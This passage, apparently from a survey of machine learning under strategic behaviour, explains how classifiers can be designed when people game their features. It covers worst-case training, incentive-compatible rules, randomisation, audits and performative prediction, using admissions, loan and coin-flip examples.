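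Kireev and colleagues tested the method on Twitter bots, card fraud and home loans. Assuming the same attack budget for every case could make a model weaker against attackers who value some cases more than others. Setting each budget by the attacker's potential gain worked well against both these attackers and attackers with a fixed sum to spend.

### Curved boundaries and neural networks

Most of these methods require a score that is linear in the features that agents can change. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) explains why linearity matters. When the boundary is straight and the cost depends on straight-line distance, all agents who move go in the same direction, so the accepted region grows by a strip of constant width. The defender can cancel this by moving the boundary back by the same amount, as the college did when it raised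 its cut-off from 60 to 70.

With a curved boundary, agents move in different directions and the accepted region changes shape. Let r be the farthest an agent can move within its budget. Anyone within r of an accepted point gets in, so the accepted region expands by r on every side. Its sharp corners become arcs with a radius of at least r, and a pocket of rejected points disappears if every point in it is within r of an accepted point. No classifier can end up admitting only the agents inside a circle of radius 0.9r, because accepting a single point admits everyone within r of it.

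A large enough neural network can normally approximate a boundary of any shape. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that it loses this ability when agents respond, and that the loss can be severe. Suppose a qualified agent sits at 10 on a line, with unqualified agents at 9.9 and 10.1, and each can move by 1. Accepting any point the qualified agent can reach also lets in at least one of the others. If the whole population consists of such groups, no classifier can do better than rejecting everyone once agents respond, even if perfect accuracy was possible on honest data. In simulations with less contrived data, the best possible accuracy fell as agents became able to move farther, but it stayed well above that of linear classifiers when the two classes were thoroughly mixed.

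Even testing a neural network is difficult, because there is no formula for the best response. The usual shortcut replaces the yes-or-no decision with the network's score and lets each agent climb it, minus the cost. Some agents then go further past the boundary than they need to, while others who could have got in never reach it. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, proposed solving the agent's actual problem instead:

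minimise c(x, z) subject to f accepting z and c(x, z) < 2.

The method attaches a penalty to each of the two conditions. It alternates between raising the penalties for conditions that fail and moving z to reduce the total. A final check returns the agent to its starting point if z is not accepted or costs too much. The search can still miss a z that meets both conditions, but a rational agent would want any z that passes the check.

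*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) compared the two methods on nine datasets. For a small neural network that predicts which bank customers will leave, the shortcut changed the outcome in 0.4% of cases and the new method changed it in 12.8%. On a dataset about mobile phones, the figures were 0% and 28.75%. The new method changed more outcomes than the shortcut on eight of the nine datasets, so tests based on the shortcut can make a network look much safer than it is.

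They also used the responses in training. A change in the network's parameters θ affects the loss l in two ways:

dl/dθ = ∂l/∂θ + (∂l/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ).

The first term treats the agents' moves as fixed, as the college did when it refitted its cut-off to last year's scores. The second accounts for how agents will change their moves in response to the new classifier. Training with both terms raised strategic accuracy from 80.75% to 85.50% on the bank data and from 61.20% to 64.19% on a set of loan records. Across all nine datasets, the average gain over ordinary training was about two percentage points, though accuracy was unchanged on one dataset and slightly worse on another. On the mobile-phone data, training with the first term alone reached 85.96%, while training with both reached only 64.46%. Adding the second term is therefore not yet a reliable improvement, and the tests covered only one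 small type of network.

Strategic training can also produce a classifier that works only if people game it. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, Geary and colleagues trained a network that classified unmanipulated features poorly but accepted every qualified agent once all of them had responded to it. They acknowledge that people who would never have thought of manipulating their data must then do so or be rejected.

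## The incentive view: make manipulation not worth its cost

A cut-off of 70 in the college example gets every decision right, but only because applicants with honest scores from 60 to 69 buy points. Under the incentive view, that spending is a fault in the rule. The goal is a rule under which nobody gains by changing their features, so that the decision-maker sees honest data and agents waste nothing. The approach comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have private information and act in their own interest.

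### Accurate is not the same as manipulation-free

Write x → z if an agent with features x can present z for less than acceptance is worth. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, call a classifier f incentive compatible if

x → z implies f(x) ≥ f(z),

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In other words, no rejected agent can afford to reach an accepted point.

Their smallest example shows that this goal differs from accuracy. Half of the population starts at a point x₁ and is unqualified, the other half starts at x₂ and is qualified, and nobody starts at x₃. Agents who start at x₂ can move to x₃, but agents who start at x₁ can only move to x₂ and cannot reach x₃.

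| Points that f accepts | Who gets in | Wrong decisions | Who manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ only | Everyone | Half | Agents at x₁ |
| x₃ only | Agents at x₂ | None | Agents at x₂ |
| All three | Everyone | Half | Nobody |
| None | Nobody | Half | Nobody |

Accepting only x₃ gives perfect strategic accuracy, but every qualified agent has to manipulate. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts x₂ must also accept x₁, so at least half of its decisions are wrong.

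Similarly, if the college admits applicants with 60, it must also admit those with 59, who could otherwise buy a point. The same argument then applies to 58 and so on down to 0. The only incentive-compatible cut-offs therefore admit everyone or nobody. Admitting nobody is more accurate, but it still gives the wrong answer for 41 of the 101 possible scores. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, give a similar example and argue that honest data is usually not worth such a loss of accuracy.

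A classifier can avoid both mistakes and manipulation if the gap between the two groups is wide enough. If no applicant had an honest score from 50 to 59, a cut-off of 60 would make no mistakes and nobody would buy points. Gaps also matter when a classifier learns from one agent at a time. Shen and colleagues show that an earlier method, the strategic perceptron, can make only finitely many mistakes and still induce manipulation forever. Their algorithms search for the boundary with the widest margin on both sides and, under suitable conditions, limit both mistakes and manipulations to a finite number.

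### Learning with the constraint, or with a penalty

To learn an incentive-compatible classifier, Zhang and Conitzer take a sample of honest, labelled cases and choose the incentive-compatible classifier with the fewest errors on it. Nobody will respond to this classifier, so its ordinary error equals its error after manipulation. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is within ε of the best that any available incentive-compatible classifier could achieve, provided that the sample size m is of the order of

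(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the size of the largest set of points in which no point leads to another, even through a chain of moves. Guarantees of this form are called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct".

Unusually, the bound does not depend on which classifiers the learner considers. A learner free to choose any classifier can normally fit every sample perfectly and learn nothing about new cases. Incentive compatibility removes most of that freedom, because a classifier may not reject x and accept z if x leads to z. In the college example, each score leads to the next, so d is 1 and a small sample is enough. But the guarantee is only relative to other incentive-compatible classifiers, and the best of those rejects every applicant.

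Zhang and Conitzer also study a learner that, as in the strategic view, accepts manipulation and minimises errors after agents respond. This learner would find the perfect rule in the three-point example. But how much data it needs depends on how complex the classifiers become once agents have responded, and that complexity can be unlimited even if the original classifiers are simple.

Lechner and Urner propose a compromise, which penalises manipulation instead of forbidding it. Their loss for a classifier h on a case with features x and label y is

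ℓ(h, x, y) = 1 if h(x) ≠ y, or if h(x) = 0 and h(z) = 1 for some z with x → z; otherwise 0.

An unqualified agent who can get accepted by manipulating their features counts as one error. So does a qualified agent whom h rejects on their true features, even if that agent could get accepted by manipulating them.

In their illustration, agents at 1 and 2 are unqualified, those at 3 and 4 are qualified, and everyone can move up by one. Maximising strategic accuracy always gives a cut-off of 4, even if many qualified agents at 3 must then move. Minimising the new loss gives a cut-off of 3 if there are fewer agents at 2 than at 3, and a cut-off of 4 if there are more. The new loss therefore lets the unqualified agents at 2 cheat their way in when this saves a larger group of qualified agents at 3 from having to move.

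The loss measures that expense only roughly, since it counts a qualified applicant who must buy one point the same as one who must buy ten. If there are equal numbers of applicants at each score, every college cut-off from 60 to 70 has the same loss, because raising the cut-off by one point excludes one more unqualified group but also makes one more qualified group buy points.

Lechner and Urner point out that their loss is a one-sided form of the worst-case loss in adversarial robustness. Unqualified agents may move anywhere within reach to cause an error, while qualified agents stay where they are. They could therefore adapt existing proofs to show that any family of classifiers learnable without manipulation remains learnable under their loss, although the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the family.

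### Why honest rules can do worse

Mechanism design often considers only rules under which agents present their features honestly, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any rule, a designer can work out what each agent would present and what decision would follow. A new rule can then give each agent that same decision in return for their honest features. Agents have no reason to lie, because honesty gets them the decision they would have obtained by manipulating, and the outcome is unchanged.

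This argument can fail when manipulation is costly. The new rule gives agents the decision without the cost of manipulating, and that cost may have been what kept other agents out. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example with a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants to accept fresh and decent crates but can judge only by how a crate looks and smells, which the seller can alter with dyes and scents. A sale is worth 20 to the seller.

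| True state | Cost to look fresh | Cost to look decent |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 |

If the buyer accepts only crates that look fresh, the seller spends 10 to make a decent crate look fresh and nothing on a rotten one, so the buyer gets exactly the crates she wants. An honest rule would have to accept crates that look decent, and the seller would then spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and still profit.

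Zhang and Conitzer prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the revelation principle holds exactly when manipulation is transitive: if x can pass as y and y can pass as z, then x can pass as z. Hiding savings at no cost meets this condition, because someone who has hidden some can always hide more. Costly changes often violate it. For example, applicants with enough resources to raise their score by 10 points but not 20 can go from 50 to 60 or from 60 to 70, but not from 50 to 70.

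The effort that separates good cases from bad ones is still wasted, but a fee can sometimes replace it. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) gives a car-insurance example in which a safe driver values insurance at 12 and a risky driver values it at 20. A perfect result on a driving test takes effort worth 10 to the safe driver and 30 to the risky one. A good result takes the safe driver no effort, but takes the risky driver effort worth 15. The insurer could require a perfect result, or it could accept a good result and charge a fee of 6. With the second option, the safe driver pays the fee and makes no effort, while the risky driver stays away because the effort and fee would total 21, more than the insurance is worth to them.

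### Putting less weight on what people can change

A decision-maker can also reduce manipulation without eliminating it, by relying less on the features that people manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. Suppose a college sets each scholarship by the formula Y = βx + β₀, where x is a test score, and wants Y to match the student's honest score η. Students respond by presenting

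x = η + mβγ,

where γ is a student's gaming ability and m measures how easy the test is to game. The more weight β the college puts on the score, the more students inflate it.

If γ were the same for everyone, the college could subtract the inflation, much as a cut-off of 70 cancelled ten bought points. But γ varies and the college can't see it, so a high score may reflect either ability or skilful gaming. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, η and γ both have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. With the best choice of β₀, the average squared error is then

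(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The error has two sources: information that gaming has destroyed, and poor use of the information that remains.

| Weight β | How the college chose it | Lost information | Poor use | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best fit to honest data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Lowest total error | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
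| 0 | Ignoring the score | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weight that predicts best on honest data does no better here than ignoring the score. Refitting helps a great deal, but the college should choose a weight below 0.68, the value at which refitting settles. That value is already the best one for the data, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. Lowering it also weakens the incentive to game, which makes every score more informative. Near 0.68 this gain is much larger than the loss in fit, so total error falls. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear rule always gives the feature less weight than any positive weight at which refitting settles. A field experiment in Kenya has since tested a related method.

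However, the college must hold back from using its data fully. Once students have responded to a weight of 0.59, a new regression would give a weight of 0.74. A lender with many competitors may be unable to hold back, because using credit scores less than its rivals do puts it at a disadvantage. The result also holds only if skill at gaming has no value to the decision-maker. An employer who cares enough about the ability to push up a measured result may want to put more weight on the feature.

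### Letting chance decide

A randomised classifier accepts some agents with a probability between 0 and 1. If acceptance is worth 1, agents have no reason to move as long as

f(z) − f(x) ≤ c(x, z) for every x and z,

where f(x) is the probability of accepting x. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, illustrate this with a feature that takes only the values 1 and 2. Half of the agents are at 1 and unqualified, half are at 2 and qualified, and moving up costs 0.5. The decision-maker can't raise the bar beyond 2, so every fixed rule is right only half of the time. Accepting everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1 makes moving pointless and raises accuracy to 75%.

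In the college example, a point costs a tenth of the value of admission, so the chance of admission can rise by just under ten percentage points for each extra point of score. Under the best such rule, the chance is near zero at a score of 55, passes 50% at about 60 and reaches 100% at about 65.

| Rule | Expected errors across the 101 scores | Points bought by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
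| Cut-off of 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut-off of 70 | 0 | 55 |
| Admit nobody | 41 | 0 |
| Gradually rising chance | About 2.5 | 0 |

Whether the gradual rule beats the cut-off of 70 depends on how much the college cares about applicants' spending. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the amount that qualified agents spend on manipulation. The 55 points are worth 5.5 admissions, so the gradual rule is better on this measure.

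For a single feature and under mild conditions on costs, it can be proved that some rule that induces no manipulation always achieves the highest efficiency. Suppose that an agent can raise their chance of acceptance from 0.4 to 0.9 by manipulating their features at a cost of 0.3, for a net value of 0.6. The decision-maker can instead offer this agent a 0.6 chance for honest features. If the agent is qualified, accuracy falls by 0.3 but the agent saves 0.3, so efficiency is unchanged. If the agent is unqualified, the lower chance improves accuracy. A yes-or-no rule cannot do this, because it cannot give an agent an intermediate chance of acceptance.

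Randomised rules are hard to maintain. Once every applicant presents an honest score, the college would do better to drop the lottery and apply a cut-off of 60. Braverman and Garg show that the decision-maker has a similar incentive to abandon any randomised rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule. The law may also require identical decisions for applicants with identical features. They therefore suggest making the features themselves noisier, for instance by restricting what the decision-maker may see. An agent near a fixed cut-off then has only a chance of acceptance, and the decision-maker cannot undo the noise afterwards. In one of their examples, decisions are more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones.

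### Audits and fines

The methods so far take the cost of manipulation as given. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the decision-maker raise it by checking claims and penalising people caught faking. If an audit detects a fake with probability p and being caught leaves the agent worse off by Δ than getting away with it, the expected price of faking is

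cost of the change + p · Δ.

Suppose the college detects bought points with probability 0.2 and fines the applicant 30, but lets the admission stand. The expected fine is 6. Admission is worth 10, so an applicant should now buy at most 4 points instead of 10. With a cut-off of 60, the number of unqualified scores that lead to admission also falls from ten to four. If a caught applicant also loses the place, Δ is 40, the expected loss is 8 and the limit is 2 points.

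In this model, detection depends on which features someone fakes, not on how much they fake them, so the expected fine is the same for one bought point as for four. A strong enough audit therefore stops all faking. If the college raises the detection probability to one third and keeps the fine at 30, the expected fine alone equals the value of admission. The college can then return to a cut-off of 60 and make no mistakes, and honest applicants pay nothing. None of the rules without audits achieved this, although the calculation leaves out the cost of the audits.

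Audits can also make honest improvement cost less than faking. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, a loan applicant can earn a credential for 0.6, inflate a reported income for 0.3 or invent assets for 0.2, and Δ is 2. If audits detect 5% of fakes, inventing assets costs 0.3 in total and is the applicant's best choice. If they detect 40%, inventing assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The lender can then keep using a predictive feature that it would otherwise have to drop or give less weight.

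More auditing can do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. In a simple version of the model, accuracy is highest at the lowest detection rate that deters faking. Beyond that point, extra checks only flag more honest applicants, who may eventually stop applying. When agents differ in how much they would lose if caught, it can be best to tolerate some faking, since deterring the people with the least to lose may do more harm than good.

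A rational applicant responds only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a 2% chance of losing 300 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 30. But someone wrongly accused loses ten times as much under the first policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that pays for audits but not for the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and the harshest penalty allowed. A planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties.

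Finding a good audit policy can also be computationally hard. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that dividing a fixed inspection budget among many features is NP-hard when agents can switch from one fake to another. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that checking whether any audit policy would make everyone report truthfully can be #P-hard (at least as hard as NP-hard) even with two agents.

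These results come from theory and simulation, and they assume that agents know the audit policy and that the decision-maker can impose the penalty. A college can penalize applicants because it can identify them, but an email provider can seldom fine a spammer. If an agent who is caught loses only the prize, audits deter much less. In the college example, a detection probability of 0.2 would reduce the largest move worth making only from 10 points to 8.

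## The performative view: the model changes the data it is judged on

Worst-case training, raised cut-offs and audits all start from a description of what the agent wants, what they can change and what each change costs them. A defender may not have that description, but does have the data from before and after each change of model. Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, built a theory on those data in 2020. Their distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and true labels that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

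### From agents to a distribution map

Data often respond to a model even when nobody is trying to game it. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that reports a fast route attracts drivers, who then slow the route down. In both cases the model changes the true outcome, which strategic classification usually holds fixed. A distribution map can describe these effects as well as gaming. It also lets the theory do without a particular cost function, because the theorems only need a limit on how far the data shift when the model changes.

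Strategic classification is the special case in which best responses generate the map. Drawing a case from D(θ) then takes three steps:

1. Draw honest features x and a true label y from the population as it was before anyone deployed a classifier.
2. Compute the agent's best response z to the model θ.
3. Return z together with the original label y.

In the college example, θ is the cut-off, so the large group of applicants is at exactly 60 in D(60) and at exactly 70 in D(70).

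The map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same data. The basic theory therefore leaves out attackers who discover new tricks in the meantime. It also assumes that everyone has finished adapting. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works. Some later models therefore let only part of the population respond in each period.

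### Stable points and optima

Write R(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ)).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. In strategic classification, this is the best classifier for a defender who commits first. A performatively stable point θ_S meets a different condition:

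R(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ R(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ.

This condition holds the data fixed at D(θ_S) while the model varies. A defender who deploys θ_S, collects new data and retrains will get θ_S back. But the condition does not compare how well θ_S does with how well another model would do on the data it would itself produce.

If the college changes its cut-off only when another one fits the latest data better, every cut-off from 65 to 70 is stable. Retraining from 60 stops at 65, the worst of these six, rather than 70, the best. Starting at 71 also leads to 65. An applicant whose honest score is 60 cannot add the eleven points needed to reach 71, and so reports 60. In the new data, people who report 60 are qualified, so the college drops its cut-off to 60, and retraining then raises it to 65 as before.

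Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads (Y = 1) is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The number μ measures how informative X is on its own, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome towards the predicted value.

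After a model θ has been in use, the model that best fits the data has the parameter μ + εθ. A stable point must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives

θ_S = μ/(1 − ε).

The performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε), provided that ε is below 1/2. The table gives the results for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Average loss |
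|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit if predictions had no effect | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable point | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimum | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

At the stable point, the predicted chance is exactly right. The optimum overstates the chance but has a lower loss, because a prediction further from 50% makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The difference in loss is small here. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.25, and the stable point achieves 94% of the largest possible reduction from that value. With ε = 0.39, it would achieve only 59%.

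The optimum can also lie on the other side of the stable point. In Frankel and Kartik's scholarship example, the college did best by putting less weight on the test score than refitting settled on, because gaming made the score less informative. In the coin example, a stronger reaction works better because the prediction makes outcomes more predictable.

The stable point and the optimum sometimes coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route where forecasting a slow trip keeps some drivers away. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute of forecast above 30 reduces the traffic delay by 0.2 minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes on rainy days is then exactly right, since 42 − 0.2 × 10 = 40. No other forecast can do better, so the stable point is also the optimum.

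### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining on the latest cases. In symbols, each new model is

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises R(θ, D(θ_t)).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges under three conditions.

The data must not react too strongly to the model. The map has sensitivity ε if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models.

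W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget in adversarial robustness.)

The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It must also be β-smooth, so a change in the model or the data changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much.

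If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. The argument follows the effect of one round of retraining on two models that are a distance d apart:

1. The data that the two models produce differ by at most εd.
2. This difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd.
3. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best-fitting models differ by at most (εβ/γ)d.

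If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable point, so ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold. In the coin example, each round multiplies the distance by 0.2, so retraining from θ = 0.1 gives 0.12, 0.124 and 0.1248, approaching the stable point at 0.125. The theorem does not cover the college example, because the number of wrong decisions is not a strongly convex loss. That example has six stable points instead of one.

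Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold. The last row of the table shows a map that jumps, which is an extreme violation of the limit on sensitivity.

| Missing condition | Loss | Response of the data | Successive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 | y = εθ | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| Smoothness | A curve with a sharp kink | y = 0.1θ | 2, −5, 2, −5, … |
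| Sensitivity below γ/β | (y − θ)² | y = 1 + 2θ | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … |
| Any finite sensitivity | (y − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1 | y = 0 if θ ≥ 1/2, otherwise y = 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

In the first row, the loss is a straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range. A tiny change in y from positive to negative moves the best fit to the other end, however small ε is. A kink in the loss has a similar effect. In the third row, a stable point exists at −1, but every round doubles the distance from it. The fourth row has no stable point. Jumps like this occur in practice when an institution acts on a threshold, such as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure.

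These examples show that the theorem would be false if any one of its conditions were dropped. Retraining may still work when a condition is missing, and the credit simulation below suggests that it often does.

A second theorem limits the distance between stable points and optima. If L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data, then

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between the stable point and the optimum. On the data from the stable point, switching to the optimum raises the loss by at least (γ/2)d², because of the curvature. The switch also changes the data, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimum's overall loss can't be higher than the stable point's, (γ/2)d² is at most Lεd, so d is at most 2Lε/γ. Retraining therefore ends near the best model when the data barely react to the model, but the bound may be too wide to be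 useful when they react strongly.

A defender whose loss is not strongly convex can add curvature by penalising models far from a chosen starting point. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for a smooth, convex loss and a sensitivity ε below 1, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge. The resulting model's risk exceeds the optimum by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε).

### The credit-scoring simulation

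To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They used real records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had.

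Each simulated applicant wanted as low a risk score as possible and paid a cost that rose with the square of the change. The best response has a simple formula:

z = x − εθ,

for the three features that applicants can change. A larger ε means cheaper changes, and it is also the sensitivity of the map. Everyone shifts by the same amount, including people whom the bank would have approved anyway. This differs from the college, where applicants stop at the cut-off and most of them never move.

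Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, it settled near the optimum for a small ε and swung back and forth for a large one. These results agree with the theorem, but the theorem covers only one of the values of ε that the researchers tried. With their penalty, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the limit on ε was at most 0.027, and only 0.01 was below it. At that value, an applicant barely games the model, responding to a weight of 1 by shifting the feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

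Retraining can evidently work far beyond the theorem's guarantee. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reused the simulator with ε = 100, thousands of times the limit, they still found a stable point by retraining until the model stopped changing. A defender whose problem fails the theorem's condition therefore learns little about whether retraining will work.

The borrowers' records were real, but their reactions came from a formula, as is typical of the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset in which a distribution map was recorded by deploying one model after another in the real world. Such a record would be slow and expensive to collect, and it would cover only the models that had been deployed. Each round of retraining also needs true labels, and a bank may wait years to learn whether an applicant who changed their features will default.

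### Updating one case at a time

The basic theorem assumes that the defender sees the whole population after each deployment. In practice, cases arrive one by one, and the defender must decide how often to release an updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every case, with "lazy" deployment, which uses many cases to improve the model before each release. Lazy deployment gives the population fewer changes to react to.

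Both converge to the stable point when ε is below γ/β. For greedy deployment, the average squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, the usual rate for learning from single cases, but with γ − εβ replacing the curvature γ in the formula. If εβ is nine-tenths of γ, only a tenth of the curvature is left, and guaranteeing the same accuracy may take about a hundred times as many updates.

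Lazy deployment needs more cases than greedy deployment but fewer releases. If the number of cases between releases grows with the square of the number of releases so far, reaching a squared distance of 0.01 takes on the order of 10 releases instead of 100. Fewer releases help when each one is expensive or forces users to adapt. In the credit simulation, greedy deployment did better with ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment did much better with ε = 100.

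### Neural networks

The convergence theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by stating its conditions in terms of the model's predictions rather than its parameters. The squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, however complicated the network is. Letting the data depend on predictions also makes sense, since two networks with different parameters but identical outputs should provoke the same response.

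Retraining provably converges if the data change little enough when the predictions change. It reaches a stable classifier if the set of prediction functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. For other sets, including ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, retraining is only guaranteed to end up close to a stable classifier.

In exchange, the map has to meet a stricter condition. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence, which is finite only if every case that can occur under one model can also occur under the other. Best responses often violate this requirement. For example, when the college moves its cut-off from 60 to 70, scores from 60 to 69 disappear from the data.

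Mofakhami and colleagues therefore study a different response, in which people the classifier rejects replace some of their features with values drawn at random from the original population. A social media user whose post is blocked, for example, might reword it and try again. Training networks on real data with this simulated response did produce stable classifiers. But random rewording is a weak attack, since a spammer who knows the filter would choose words that get through.

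### Stability without continuity

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the restrictions on the map by letting the defender choose at random among several models. A result that covers every map needs some randomisation, because the jumping map in the table above has no single stable model. Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can be hard. Farina and Perdomo cite a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that the task is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is above 1. This means it is at least as hard as computing equilibria of games, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

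Their result uses the idea of regret from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a model in each round and then sees its loss. After T rounds,

regret = total loss of the models used − total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods have this property, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes.

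Suppose that a defender runs such an algorithm for T rounds, and then picks one of the T models at random for each new case. Call this mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T, on average over the random cases that the algorithm sees. The proof is short:

1. No-regret guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses each round's loss after seeing the model. A population that reacts to the model is one such opponent, so the guarantee applies whatever the map looks like.
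2. The regret per round is the average advantage that the best single model would have had on the cases that actually arrived.
3. Each case is a fair draw from the data that the current model produces, so the differences between the sampled cases and the full distributions average out to zero.

The jumping map shows the result at work. Retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the defender fits each model to all the data so far, starting from 0, the sequence is

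0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

The models approach 1/2, and about half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. No fixed prediction beats 1/2 on such data. In this case, 1/2 is also the performative optimum.

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T for strongly convex losses and in proportion to 1/√T for other convex losses. A version of the theorem covers data that depend on every model used so far, so it can include attackers who remember earlier models or adapt slowly. This version guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that arrived.

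The mixture theorem also assumes that people react to the particular model the defender has drawn. This is reasonable for schools, because a student responds to the prediction made about them. It is less clearly reasonable for a spam filter that draws a new model for every message. The spammer has to write the message before the draw, so they would respond to the whole mixture, as applicants do under the randomised rules that Braverman and Garg studied.

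### What stability is worth to a defender

A stable model can be poor without the defender noticing, because retraining leaves it unchanged and its error on new data matches what the defender expects. The college's cut-off of 65 is an example.

Retraining can make a model steadily worse. This happens in the coin example when X carries no information of its own (μ = 0), the prediction has a strong effect (ε = 0.8), and θ is restricted to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The performative risk is then 0.25 − 0.6θ². Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so a defender who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, then 0.32, and so on towards 0. The performative risk rises from 0.10 to 0.15, then 0.19, and so on towards its maximum of 0.25. Every condition of the convergence theorem holds, but retraining converges to the worst model in the range. The bound on the distance between stable points and optima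 also holds, but it is too wide to exclude any model in the range. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier researchers had found cases in which stable solutions maximise the performative risk.

This cannot happen against a worst-case attacker. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that adversarial attacks also define a distribution map, because the attacker changes each image in response to the model. They describe adversarial training as retraining by small steps. If the attacker always finds the most damaging change within a fixed budget, then for every model θ,

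PR(θ) ≥ R(θ, D(θ_S)) ≥ R(θ_S, D(θ_S)) = PR(θ_S).

The first inequality holds because attacks designed for θ do at least as much damage to θ as attacks designed for θ_S. The second is the definition of stability. Any stable model is therefore optimal, although one may not exist. The first inequality fails for agents with goals of their own, because their response to θ may hurt the defender less than their response to θ_S would. Applicants who face a cut-off of 70 raise their scores in a way that helps the college tell them apart. A defender who only retrains never discovers this, because the data from a cut-off of 65 do not show what applicants would do at 70.

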